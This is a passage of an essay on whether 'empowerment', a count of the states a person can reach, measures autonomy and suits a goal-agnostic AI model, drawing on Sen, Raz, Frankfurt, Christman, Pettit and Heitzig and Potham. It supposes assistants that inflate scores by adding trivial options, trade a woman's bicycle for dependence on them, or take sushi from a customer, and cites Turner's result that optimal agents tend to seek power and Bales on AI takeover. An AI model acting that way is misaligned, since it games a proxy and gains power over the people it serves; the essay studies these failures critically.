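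Sen's objection applies to the theorem's assumption of indifference between single-option menus. Anyone who thinks that a menu with only a good apple offers more freedom than one with only a rotten apple rejects this assumption, and the proof depends on it. A defender can reply that neither menu leaves any choice, so the good apple is better for the person but doesn't make her freer. That reply works fairly well for apples but is harder to accept for three terrible options, because we care about a person's freedom partly for what she can do with it.

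Foster explains why economists count options. Without information about preferences, the only uncontroversial rule ranks one menu above another when it contains everything on the other and something more. That rule leaves most pairs unranked, such as {tea, milk} and {coffee}, where neither menu contains the other. Counting ranks every pair, but with what Foster calls "profound arbitrariness". A goal-agnostic assistant faces the same problem, because it has to choose among futures that don't contain one another and has no preferences to go by. Counting lets it rank those futures whether or not there is a good reason for the ranking.

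### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose someone can get to work by train or by red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. She now has three options if we count each bus separately. The following table shows what happens if the company later runs buses in four colors, or if she gets a bicycle and a taxi instead.

| Ways to get to work | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Train, bus | 2 | 1.00 |
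| Train, red bus, blue bus | 3 | 1.58 |
| Train, bus in any of four colors | 5 | 2.32 |
| Train, bus, bicycle, taxi | 4 | 2.00 |

Splitting one option into four trivial variants, such as buses painted different colours, more than doubles the traveller's score. If an assistant trying to maximise that score could either paint the buses or provide the bicycle and the taxi, it would paint the buses.

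Independence is the problem here. A menu with only the train offers as much freedom as a menu with only the blue bus, so independence requires the two menus to remain tied when the red bus is added to both. But {train, red bus} offers two ways of traveling, while {blue bus, red bus} offers only two colors of bus. How much freedom an option adds depends on what is already on the menu, and independence doesn't allow for that.

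Empowerment has a partial defense because it counts only distinct states. If the description of the world leaves out the color of the bus, all four buses lead to the same state and the score stays at 1 bit. Leaving out a bus's color is an easy decision, but in general, deciding what to leave out requires judging what people care about, which a goal-agnostic measure was supposed to avoid.

Describing everything in equal detail doesn't avoid that judgment, because the world isn't equally detailed everywhere. If each option splits into the same number of variants, k, every score rises by log₂ k and the ranking stays the same. But a room full of switches, like the seven in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, would outscore an empty room next door under any description that recorded the switches.

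Measuring the commuter's actual behavior doesn't fix this either. If she takes the train half the time and otherwise boards whichever bus comes first, with each color equally likely, her actions carry 1 bit of information when there is one bus and 2 bits when there are four. The figure stays at 1 bit only if she takes the same color every time she rides a bus.

Economists have tried to account for differences between options instead of just counting them. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing menus by the range they cover. If jobs differ only in weekly hours, a menu with a 10-hour job and a 60-hour job has a wide range, and adding a 59-hour job doesn't widen it. But adding a 35-hour job doesn't widen it either, though many people would want that job most. Another rule, one of those that Ferreira and colleagues tested, counts an option only if it isn't similar to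 one already on the menu. This works once someone has specified which options are similar.

### The pit and the island

Joseph Raz made the case against counting options with two stories in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he was writing about autonomy rather than freedom of choice. In one, a man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can hardly move. He can decide whether to eat or sleep now or later, and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has a chance to think about anything else.

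Raz held that neither the man in the pit nor the hounded woman is autonomous. The man has only trivial choices, and almost every choice the woman makes could kill her. For Raz, an adequate range of options must include choices that shape a life as well as small ones, and the options must differ from one another. A flat in town and a house in the suburbs offer more choice than a hundred identical houses. The need to survive also must not dominate most of the person's decisions.

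The man in the pit has three independent yes-or-no choices, which give eight states, or 3 bits. The woman in the hall with three doors can make the same choices, such as whether to scratch her ear, so a fair comparison includes them in her description. She then has 4 × 8 = 32 states, or 5 bits. Without them she has only 2 bits, fewer than the man.

The island is a harder case for the measure, because describing both women in the same detail doesn't help. Suppose the state records only where the hunted woman is and whether she is alive. On open ground she could reach any of 61 places in five steps. If the animal would catch her on the way to all but 16 of them, she could end up alive in one of 16 places or dead, which makes 17 states and about 4.09 bits. The woman in the hall, described the same way, has 2 bits. A longer horizon wouldn't reverse the order as long as the hunted woman can keep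 escaping. Her higher score reflects how much she controls what happens next, even though she has no control over what her life is about.

In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall supposes that the man ended up in the pit through bad luck alone, without anyone pushing or tricking him. The man still can't lead his life on his own terms, which suggests that autonomy requires options as well as freedom from interference. That supports treating something like empowerment as a necessary condition for autonomy.

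But Wall rejects the idea that more is always better, even for a score that combines the number of options with their variety. The quality of the options matters separately, and Wall divides it into how well they serve the person's own outlook and how worthwhile they really are. A set of excellent options that don't interest her does nothing for her autonomy. Wall asks for more than Raz does, because he thinks we should look for the best set of options rather than an adequate one, but the best set need not be the largest.

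Bad options may belong in the count. Raz thought they contribute nothing to the value of autonomy, but *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues this is too strong. Wall agrees that for some people an adequate range of options has to include some that are in some way immoral. Someone who keeps a promise she could easily have broken has done something that someone with no way to break it has not. So an assistant couldn't correct the count just by leaving out the options that look bad.

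### Whether an unwanted option can hurt

Strict monotonicity might seem the safest of the axioms. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes from Pomona College, gives the usual reasoning that a person can decline an extra option, so she is no worse off if she doesn't want it and better off if she does. The same reasoning applies to empowerment, whose formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing among actions, including ways that never use the new one. Giving a person another action therefore can't lower her score if everything else stays the same.

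Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *Is more choice better than less?*, argued that more choice is not always better. Choosing takes time, effort and information, and comparing more options can take more effort than the best of them is worth. Having a choice also makes a person responsible for it. Parents who could have tested for a genetic condition may be blamed for not testing, though nobody could have blamed them before the test existed. And once other people know that someone has an option, they may press her to take it. For example, a robber has reason to threaten a night clerk who can open the safe, but not one who can't.

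Empowerment could, in principle, register the clerk's problem. If robbers tie up clerks who know the combination, "everything else" has not stayed the same, and a model that included the robbers would show the clerk with fewer reachable states. The parents' case is harder to capture. They can still reach every outcome they could reach before, but doing nothing now has a different meaning. A state description could include blame, but it would then have to include much of the moral life of the people around them.

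Dworkin's argument shows that people can ignore an extra option in some cases but not in others. It doesn't show that people generally have too many options. An assistant that assumed a user could always ignore extra options would keep adding settings, alerts and alternatives for her to turn down, and each would raise her score.

### Freedom as such

The political philosopher Ian Carter gives the best-developed defense of counting in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practice a religion, from the value of being free, whatever the freedom is for. He compares freedom to money, which people want partly to buy things they have in mind and partly because they don't yet know what they will want. Someone told exactly what she must spend her money on would lose something, even if she approved of every purchase. Freedom in general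 is useful in the same way to people whose values change and who are still finding out what is worth doing.

Carter also argues against weighting options by their worth. If a person's freedom were simply the value of her options, then demanding that people be freer would only mean demanding that they have better things, and there would be no separate reason to care about freedom. A measure that leaves out the worth of options keeps how free someone is separate from how good her options are, so people can say that the woman with three terrible options is as free as the woman with three excellent ones but much worse off.

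To deal with the buses, Carter measures an action's physical extent in space and time, using units of equal size. Boarding a blue bus involves nearly the same movements as boarding a red one, so the second bus should add little to measured freedom. The grid worlds in which researchers first computed empowerment are similar, since every cell has the same area. But measuring by extent oddly treats a square mile of desert as equal to a square mile of city, because both offer the same room to move.

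Some philosophers dispute that freedom is valuable for its own sake. Pellegrino argues that it only makes other things valuable, because certain actions are worth something only when a person does them freely. On this account, alternatives matter because they make what she does something she chose, and once she has enough for that, it is hard to see what a hundred more would add. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they can't all be true. One is that a menu offers some valuable freedom if rational people could disagree about which of its items is best. Even this condition depends on what people might reasonably want, not just on the number of items.

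Most people seem to side with Carter. Ferreira and colleagues showed 4,902 participants in ten countries fifteen pairs of menus, set in the context of choosing a hospital, and asked which menu in each pair offered more freedom, which contained the best option, and which was better overall. The large majority judged freedom by rules based on size. More than 80% at least once preferred the freer menu overall even though its best option was no better than the other menu's. Participants did this in 48% of the cases where they could. But when they judged which menu was better overall, they most commonly used rules based on quality.

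The survey is good evidence that counting options comes close to measuring what people mean by "freedom of choice", and that people value this freedom for more than the outcomes it brings. It is weaker support for an assistant that maximizes options. Ferreira and colleagues recommend enlarging small menus, such as a single assigned school or hospital, and people who want a third hospital to choose from may not want a thirtieth. The participants also distinguished freedom from what was best overall, a distinction that an assistant trained on empowerment alone would not make.

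### Flexibility and future tastes

Carter's point about changing values suggests another way to value options, which economists had worked out twenty years earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If she already knew her later tastes, two menus combined could never be worth more to her than the better of the two, because the best item on the combined menu would have to come from one of them. Yet people often do want the combined menu more than either part. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and valued a menu by

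V(M) = Σ p(t) · max over x in M of u(x, t).

Here M is the menu, t is a taste she might turn out to have, p(t) is its probability, and u(x, t) is what item x would be worth to her if she had that taste. For each possible taste, she finds the value of the best item on the menu, and then she averages those values.

One condition is that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one it contains, which excludes people who would rather not face a temptation. Another is that if adding a blue bus to a menu that includes a red bus doesn't benefit a person, then adding it to any longer menu that includes the red bus doesn't benefit her either. Nobody has to define similarity in advance, because two buses count as duplicates if they would be worth the same to her under every taste she might have.

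To see how far this value can differ from a count of options, suppose the commuter doesn't know what she will want tomorrow. She is equally likely to be in a hurry or to want fresh air. If she is in a hurry, the train is worth 10 to her, any bus 4 and the bicycle 2. If she wants fresh air, the bicycle is worth 10, any bus 4 and the train 2.

| Menu | Options | Bits | Expected value of best item |
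|---|---|---|---|
| Four buses | 4 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Train | 1 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Train, one bus | 2 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Train, four buses | 5 | 2.32 | 7 |
| Train, bicycle | 2 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Train, bicycle, four buses | 6 | 2.58 | 10 |

The train alone is worth more to her than a choice of four buses. The train and the bicycle together are worth more than the train and all four buses, even though they give her two options instead of five, because she is uncertain about two things and the train and the bicycle cover both.

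The two measures agree when each option's worth is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of N options is then worth N/(N + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.8 for four, so a longer menu is always worth more on average. Foster describes a similar result for a measure proposed by Kenneth Arrow, which averages over possible preferences much as Kreps's formula does. When every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count. Myers and colleagues used a comparable assumption to reach their guarantee for effective empowerment, namely that no state is more likely than another to matter to the person.

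So counting options amounts to assuming that a person might want anything, with no pattern. That may be the best assumption available to an assistant that knows nothing about people, but it isn't neutral, because it treats the red bus and the blue bus as no more alike than either is to the train. Even where bits and expected value rank sets of options in the same order, they differ on how much an extra option adds. Going from 16 random options to 17 adds about 0.09 bits but raises the expected value of the best one by only about 0.003. An assistant that weighed bits against the person's time or money would therefore keep adding options long after they stopped being worth it.

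Kreps's formula requires a list of the tastes a person might have and the probability of each, which a goal-agnostic assistant lacks. Knowing that commuters care about speed and fresh air but not about paint would be enough here. This is much less than knowing what this commuter wants today.

Kreps's formula is incomplete as an account of autonomy because, unlike empowerment, it doesn't account for who makes the choice. It values extra options only because tastes may change. If the commuter were certain to be in a hurry, the train alone would be worth as much as any longer menu, and if Jill's tastes were equally certain, her single job would again be as good as her broad array. Wall describes a person who has no control over her life but happens to get what she would have chosen, and he judges that her life is missing something. The formula doesn't capture this, because it takes the best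 item for each taste regardless of who picks it. If an assistant that read the commuter's mood perfectly put her on the train or the bicycle each morning and never let her decide, the value would still be 10, but her empowerment would be zero, as it was with the robot that picked the right destination for her.

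## Autonomy as governing oneself

Economists' menus and empowerment scores both describe what a person could bring about. Many philosophers think autonomy depends instead on how a person's motives relate to what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such accounts usually require both competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and motives that are authentically the person's own.

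If these philosophers are right, autonomy cannot be measured by counting outcomes. Empowerment depends only on how the world responds to a person's possible actions, written P(s′ | s, a), and effective empowerment also depends on her policy, written π(a | s). Two people with the same P and the same π therefore get the same scores, whatever their reasons for acting. If two such people can differ in autonomy, then neither score, nor any other quantity that depends only on P and π, is identical to autonomy. The two scores also differ from autonomy if P can change while a person's motives, and the way they lead her to act, stay the same.

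### Three tests of a motive

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is about free will, but its account became one of the most influential models of autonomy. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Course notes from Pomona College define a person's will as the desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition as a desire that some particular desire be her will. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand her patients, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt's test is whether the person wants to be moved by the desire that moved her.

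Frankfurt compared addicts who differ only in their attitude to their own desires. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Suppose all three live in the same town on the same income and take the drug every evening. They have the same P and π, so they have the same empowerment and effective empowerment. Yet Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, while a force that isn't his own moves the unwilling one.

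A defender of the measure could reply that the addicts would behave differently in other situations. If a doctor offered them a cure, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse, so an observer could learn a lot about them. But the cure adds the same outcome to both men's options, so their empowerment stays equal. Their effective empowerment also stays equal, because each man's response is certain and so carries no information. The formula doesn't use the difference between their responses, even though π includes it.

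A variant of empowerment that measured a person's control over her own will would do a little better. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, restates freedom of the will as a conditional: a person has it if her will is the one she wants, and if she would have had a different will had she wanted a different one. We could treat this as a channel whose input is the desire she wants to act on and whose output is the desire she does act on. For someone who can resist a cigarette or give in, as she sees fit, the capacity is 1 bit. For both the unwilling and the willing addict it is zero, because each would act on the craving whichever desire he wanted to act on. Frankfurt accepts that the willing addict's will isn't free, but holds that he acts of his own free will, because he has the will he wants. So even this capacity wouldn't show whether a person endorses what he does, and calculating it would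 require access to his mind.

Frankfurt's test also leaves open where the endorsement came from. Holton, in *Free Will XII*, a set of lecture notes, supposes that a hypnotist implants a second-order desire in someone. If the person's other desires then conform to it, Frankfurt's account seems to count him as free. Requiring a third-order desire doesn't help, because a hypnotist could implant that too. But Holton thinks that someone who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving for cigarettes still acts of his own free will afterwards.

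In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Gerald Dworkin added a requirement that deals with the hypnotist. A person must identify with the influences that motivate her, and the process by which she comes to identify with them must meet certain procedural constraints. Philosophers call this second condition procedural independence. Dworkin kept it in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), but put less weight on identifying with a desire and more on being able to reflect on it and accept or change it. The test is then whether her reflection is her own or something has subverted it, such as a hypnotist, an upbringing or an AI system. Dworkin put no limit on what an autonomous person may want, which could include a life of obedience.

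John Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, asked how the desire itself arose. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she was in a position to reflect on how it developed;
2. she didn't resist that development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
3. her lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she chose that influence with a clear head;
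4. her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational.

These conditions are about the process and not the result. Christman thinks the autonomy of someone in love depends on her attitude to how she came to be in love, not on whom she loves. The test can give the wrong answer, since someone may love playing the piano but hate the way her teacher drilled her.

Christman's main example is a woman whose culture taught her that wives should be humble and subservient, however unhappy or badly treated they are. She then enters a new culture that offers women plenty of opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she wants, and she still wants to stay. She may well approve of her own deference and so pass Frankfurt's test, but she fails Christman's because her upbringing gave her no chance to weigh her emerging values against reasonable alternatives.

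### Few outcomes, willingly accepted

We can put numbers on such cases by defining the state as the place where a person ends the day and assuming that people always get where they set out to go. An ordinary town resident on foot could end the day in any of 64 places, which gives 6 bits of empowerment. The figures are invented, but the comparisons don't depend on their exact size.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, imagined that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes, is glad of the company and stays willingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* points out that he doesn't know he can't leave. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty.

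Suppose someone quietly unlocks the door. The man can now reach 64 places instead of one, so his empowerment rises from 0 to 6 bits. He still wants to stay for the same reasons, and he does. His motives relate to his action just as they did before. He fits a possibility that Holton finds in Frankfurt's account, where people lose their freedom of action without realizing it but still control their will as before.

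Locke defined liberty as the power to do something or refrain from it, according to the preference of one's own mind, and empowerment is a fairly good measure of that. The man in the locked room has no liberty by Locke's definition and zero empowerment by the formula. The same is true of another of Locke's examples, a man who falls into the water when a bridge breaks, though he would much prefer not to fall. But Locke insisted that liberty is different from volition. He thought that asking whether the will is free made as little sense as asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square.

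Locke's example of the locked room is limited evidence about autonomy. The man governs himself only as long as he happens not to want to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between being autonomous as a person and being autonomous with respect to one motive or activity, and Locke's example bears only on a single decision, to stay for an afternoon's conversation.

A woman who freely takes monastic vows is a better example, because she knows what she is giving up and that it is for life. Suppose she thinks about it for years, talks to nuns who stayed and nuns who left, and then enters an enclosed convent where she can end each day in one of four places. Her empowerment falls from 6 bits to 2. She wants to be moved by devotion, nobody tricked her into wanting this, and she approves of how the desire developed, so she passes the tests of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman.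 Another woman lives in the same convent under the same rule because her family taught her from childhood that any other life meant damnation, and kept her away from anyone who might have disagreed. Her empowerment is also 2 bits, but on Christman's account she is much less autonomous.

A vow doesn't remove any outcomes, so if the gate is open, either nun can walk back into town and her empowerment is still 6 bits. Only a locked gate, or the loss of the money she gave away, lowers it. Effective empowerment falls even with the gate open. It reaches zero if the rule fixes a nun's every step and she always follows it, as it did for the woman who always took the third door. Michael Bratman's work on plans suggests that a nun's earlier decision is part of how she governs herself now, but her reasons for taking the vow affect neither score.

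### Many outcomes and a craving

If Frankfurt's unwilling addict can reach any of 64 places in a day on foot, his empowerment is 6 bits. If an assistant then gives him a car and enough money to reach any of 1,024 places, his empowerment rises to 10 bits, but he still drives to his dealer. Locke described a drinker in a similar position, who sees that he is losing his health and his estate, resolves between bouts to do better, and promises himself each time that this is the last.

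One might object that the addict has fewer options than this suggests, because he can't choose to stay off the drug. We can add that to the model by letting the state also record whether he has taken the drug that day. Someone who can choose whether to take it then has twice as many possible outcomes as someone who has to take it.

| Man | Outcomes within reach | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Addict on foot | 64 | 6 |
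| Former addict on foot | 128 | 7 |
| Addict with car and money | 1,024 | 10 |
| Former addict with car and money | 2,048 | 11 |

A cure would add 1 bit to the addict's score, while the car and the money add 4. An assistant that maximized empowerment and could provide only one of these would buy him the car. The unwilling addict would presumably choose the cure, because when he reflects on his life, he most wants to be free of the craving. The formula counts his compulsion only as a missing option, which lowers his score no more than losing any other yes-or-no choice would.

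How much the example shows about the unwilling addict's life as a whole depends on how much of that life the craving controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes addicted smokers as generally autonomous people who, on some views, can't control their smoking. If the unwilling addict is like them, the car may help him run the rest of his life, but if getting the drug takes up most of his day, the car may mainly help him do that.

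The wife in Christman's example has no craving to overcome. Her empowerment in her new town is 6 bits, or 7 if the modeled state also includes whether she has left her husband, because he would let her go. Christman considers the opportunities open to her irrelevant to what makes her unfree.

### Contentment under another's control

Some philosophers would accept what these examples show about high scores but not about low ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marina Oshana is one of several who require substantive as well as procedural independence. A person must be free of external constraint, especially from other people, in forming her desires and plans. Someone who lives under another person's authority then isn't autonomous, even if she freely chose that position and is content with it. Philosophers call such views relational because they make autonomy depend on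 a person's relations with others. On these views, the nun who obeys a superior doesn't govern herself, so her low score is correct.

The usual objection is that this gives up neutrality about how people should live. If nobody can autonomously live a life of obedience, then "autonomous" applies only to lives that a particular political or philosophical outlook approves of. Relational theorists can reply that a purely procedural account doesn't explain why people value autonomy so much, and that reasonable people may share the values they build in. In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Walsh defends the procedural side in a discussion of willing slaves and deferential housewives. She proposes applying procedural conditions to a person's past, present and future, which would reveal an oppressive upbringing without ruling out any way of life in advance. For the nun in the convent, a condition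 on the future might require that she can still reconsider her vows and act on her conclusion. Her autonomy would then depend partly on her options, though the option to leave would be enough.

Even if Oshana is right, empowerment is only a rough measure of control by other people. If a rockfall blocks the door, nobody controls Locke's man, but he has 0 bits, just as he would if a jailer had locked him in. A slave who travels on a rich owner's business might be able to reach 1,024 places, while a free laborer on foot could reach 64. Empowerment bears more directly on Raz's requirement of an adequate range of options, since a person with 0 bits throughout her life would fail that requirement whatever the cause.

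### Options that someone else can take back

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that having many options doesn't make a person free if they have them only because someone else allows it. In his republican theory, a master who can interfere with a slave dominates him even if the master is kind and never does so. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) cites Pettit for this point and distinguishes power-to, the capacity to act that empowerment roughly measures, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power over others is not always domination, and Bales repeats the example of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. Such power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, which plausibly depends on whether its holder could use it against the other person's interests.

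Suppose a woman has a bicycle and can reach four places on her own, which gives her 2 bits. An assistant offers to drive her to any of 64 places, but only if she gives up the bicycle. She agrees, and her score rises to 6 bits. Let q be the chance that, on a given day, the assistant refuses to take her wherever she asks to go, leaving her at the roadside, which isn't one of the 64 places. Her empowerment is then

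E = (1 − q) log₂ 64 = 6(1 − q).

If the assistant never refuses, she has 6 bits, as many as if she could drive herself. If it refuses one day in twenty, she has 5.7. Her score stays above the 2 bits she had with the bicycle until the assistant refuses two days in three, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would offer her this bargain even if it expected to refuse on most days. For Pettit, what matters is that she depends on the assistant's discretion even at q = 0, and the formula has no term for that dependence.

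Empowerment does register some domination. *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will* (Speaks, 2009) quotes a 1969 example of Frankfurt's in which a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. In a model that includes Black, Jones has 0 bits of empowerment with respect to this action, because he will perform it whatever he is inclined to do. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened. A republican could agree and still say that Black dominates Jones. The score reflects Black's power because Black would block some of Jones's choices. A master who would in fact allow every choice has the same kind of power, but that power does not change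 P.

One possible repair is to score what the woman could reach if the assistant behaved as badly as it could. If the assistant couldn't take the bicycle by force, she would have 2 bits with the bicycle and none without it. But a neighbor could also lock her in a cellar, so assuming the worst that other people are physically able to do would put nearly everyone at zero. Laws that hold the neighbor to account help keep that ability from being domination. Bales similarly allows that institutions among AI systems could limit their power over people or make it legitimate. The repaired score would therefore depend on a judgment about which powers are adequately checked, which can't be determined from the number of reachable states.

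A person may also lose the ability to manage without the assistant. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as competence together with authentic values, and reviews evidence on how AI decision support affects each. In a study by Darvishi and colleagues, an AI tool helped students give concrete and relevant feedback on one another's work. Without it, they wrote shorter and more generic comments that more often needed revision. The study didn't cover long-term effects, and doing worse without the tool than with it doesn't show that the students had become worse than they were before using it. Wessel's study of financial professionals gives more direct evidence. The professionals reported that as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided.

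Buijsman and colleagues don't think every such loss matters. A programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may lose nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant's help. But a score calculated with the assistant running wouldn't distinguish her from someone who can no longer judge whether the assistant is right.

### What each account leaves of the claim

None of these accounts supports equating empowerment with autonomy. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts don't make empowerment necessary for autonomy either, at least for a single decision, because Locke's man can pass their tests with 0 bits of empowerment. They also give no general reason to expect people with more options to endorse their motives more often, which would have to be true for empowerment to serve as a proxy for autonomy. Frankfurt did value freedom of action, which empowerment partly measures. In a passage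 that Sider quotes, Frankfurt wrote that someone with both freedom of action and freedom of the will has all the freedom one could desire.

On Christman's account, empowerment could still be a weak proxy for autonomy. A girl who grows up among several ways of life can compare what she is coming to want with the alternatives, so a wide range of options early on should make autonomous desires more likely. What helps her, though, is knowing about the alternatives and being able to take them seriously. The wife in Christman's example got her 6 bits of empowerment after her upbringing had settled what she wanted.

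The claim that empowerment is necessary for autonomy gets the most support from Raz's account, on which a person with too few options cannot live autonomously. Relational accounts such as Oshana's support it only in part, because they focus on control by other people, which often but not always lowers empowerment. On Oshana's view, an assistant that kept people above some minimum empowerment score would also have to determine who or what was keeping a person's score low.

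Pettit's theory is about freedom rather than autonomy, but it counts against using empowerment as a proxy for either when the assistant provides the options. The woman who gives up her bicycle gains 4 bits of empowerment, but the same exchange makes her more dependent. A builder who accepted Pettit's view couldn't take the woman's higher score as a sign that the assistant had made her freer.

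## Measuring the goals a person could attain instead

A person with high empowerment can still be unable to get anything she wants. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, agree that the measure is flawed but think a similar one can work. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed scoring how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. They revised this measure of power the following year in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

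Their assistant is still goal-agnostic. It uses a list of goals a person might have and a model of how she would act if she had each one, but it does not infer which goal she has. Heitzig and Potham want it to rely mostly on the structure of the world, meaning the possible states, actions and probabilities, rather than on an understanding of what things mean to people. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make an assistant safe and useful.

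### Scoring one goal at a time

A goal, on this approach, is a condition of the world, represented by the set of states in which it holds. A person's capability C for a goal g in state s follows from three rules:

- If g already holds in s, C is 1.
- If g doesn't hold and nothing more can happen, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the expected value of C in the next state.

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so C is the probability that she would eventually attain the goal g, reduced for the time it takes. The probability depends on what the robot does and on how she would act if she pursued g, including the mistakes she would make.

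If γ is 0.99 and the kitchen door works, the woman in the hall with three doors has a capability of 0.99 for reaching the kitchen. If the door sticks half the time, she can push again, so her capability is 0.495 + 0.495² + 0.495³ and so on, or about 0.98. A door that only delays her lowers her capability very little, as long as she has time to keep trying.

Individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

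I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k, which equals her empowerment when each goal is a single reachable state. The two measures can differ when outcomes depend partly on chance. The table below uses ζ = 2 and no discounting.

| Situation | Capabilities | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
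|---|---|---|---|
| She picks either of two prizes | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She picks one of two coins to toss, each with its own two prizes | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| She gets the same prize whatever she does | 1, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One coin decides between two prizes whatever she does | ½, ½ | 0 bits | −1 bit |

When she picks a coin, the prize reveals which coin she picked, so her action carries 1 bit. But she can't count on getting any particular prize. Her capability for each of the four prizes is ½. With ζ = 2, the squared capabilities sum to 4 × ¼ = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so her power is 0 bits. When a single coin decides between two prizes, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and her power is −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham intend this negative score, since they describe nature as having all the power in this case. Full control over the two prizes would score 1 bit.

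This measure corrects a fault, because people who want something usually care whether they will get it, not just whether their choice had some effect. But the third room still scores 0 bits, because once the woman has gone in and the door has closed, the only goal she can attain is being there.

### Where the formula comes from

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives the formula for individual power from seven axioms:

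- Neutrality: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Monotonicity: power rises continuously with each capability.
- Independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two states, how attainable it is doesn't affect which state gives more power.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that she can't attain changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
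- Delay: discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which state ranks higher.
- Additivity: if two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each.

Neutrality, monotonicity, independence and the rule about unreachable goals imply that the measure sums some function of each capability, C. Reliability requires that function to curve upwards, and the condition on delay restricts it to a power, C^ζ with ζ above 1. Additivity then requires taking the logarithm of the sum. If a person can choose among four rooms and, separately, between two dinners, she has eight combined goals and 3 bits, 2 for the rooms and 1 for the dinners.

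The formula for capability, C, is less well justified. The axioms for C allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

The proposal is inspired by Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Philosophers in that tradition have often tried to say which capabilities matter most. Heitzig and Potham cite the difficulty of compiling such a list, and instead treat any condition a person might want as a possible goal. This is a large departure from Sen, who objected to counting options because some are worth more than others. When every goal is either certain or impossible to attain, neutrality between goals makes individual power a count of attainable goals.

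### Earlier measures of what an agent could do

Goal-based power also borrows from research on side effects, which tries to stop an AI system from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

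average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0),

where R is a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. This is relative reachability. An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so it pays a larger penalty.

The choice of baseline affects people near the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it would have made the starting state impossible to restore.

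Attainable utility, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states in relative reachability with a set of reward functions. It averages how much the agent's action changes the best result the agent could achieve under each function. The two measures are closely related if each function rewards only reaching one state. Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid because it is a probability of reaching a goal, as in relative reachability, but the goal can be any condition a person might value.

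Turner and colleagues also defined power formally, roughly as the average value an agent could attain from a state across many possible reward functions. They proved that optimal agents tend to seek power in this sense, which is one reason people worry about very capable AI. Their theorem is about the agent's own power, whereas Heitzig and Potham measure the human's. They also model how she would really act instead of assuming that she acts perfectly.

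### What changes when people make mistakes

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Suppose a person faces k options, each of which attains a different goal, and picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

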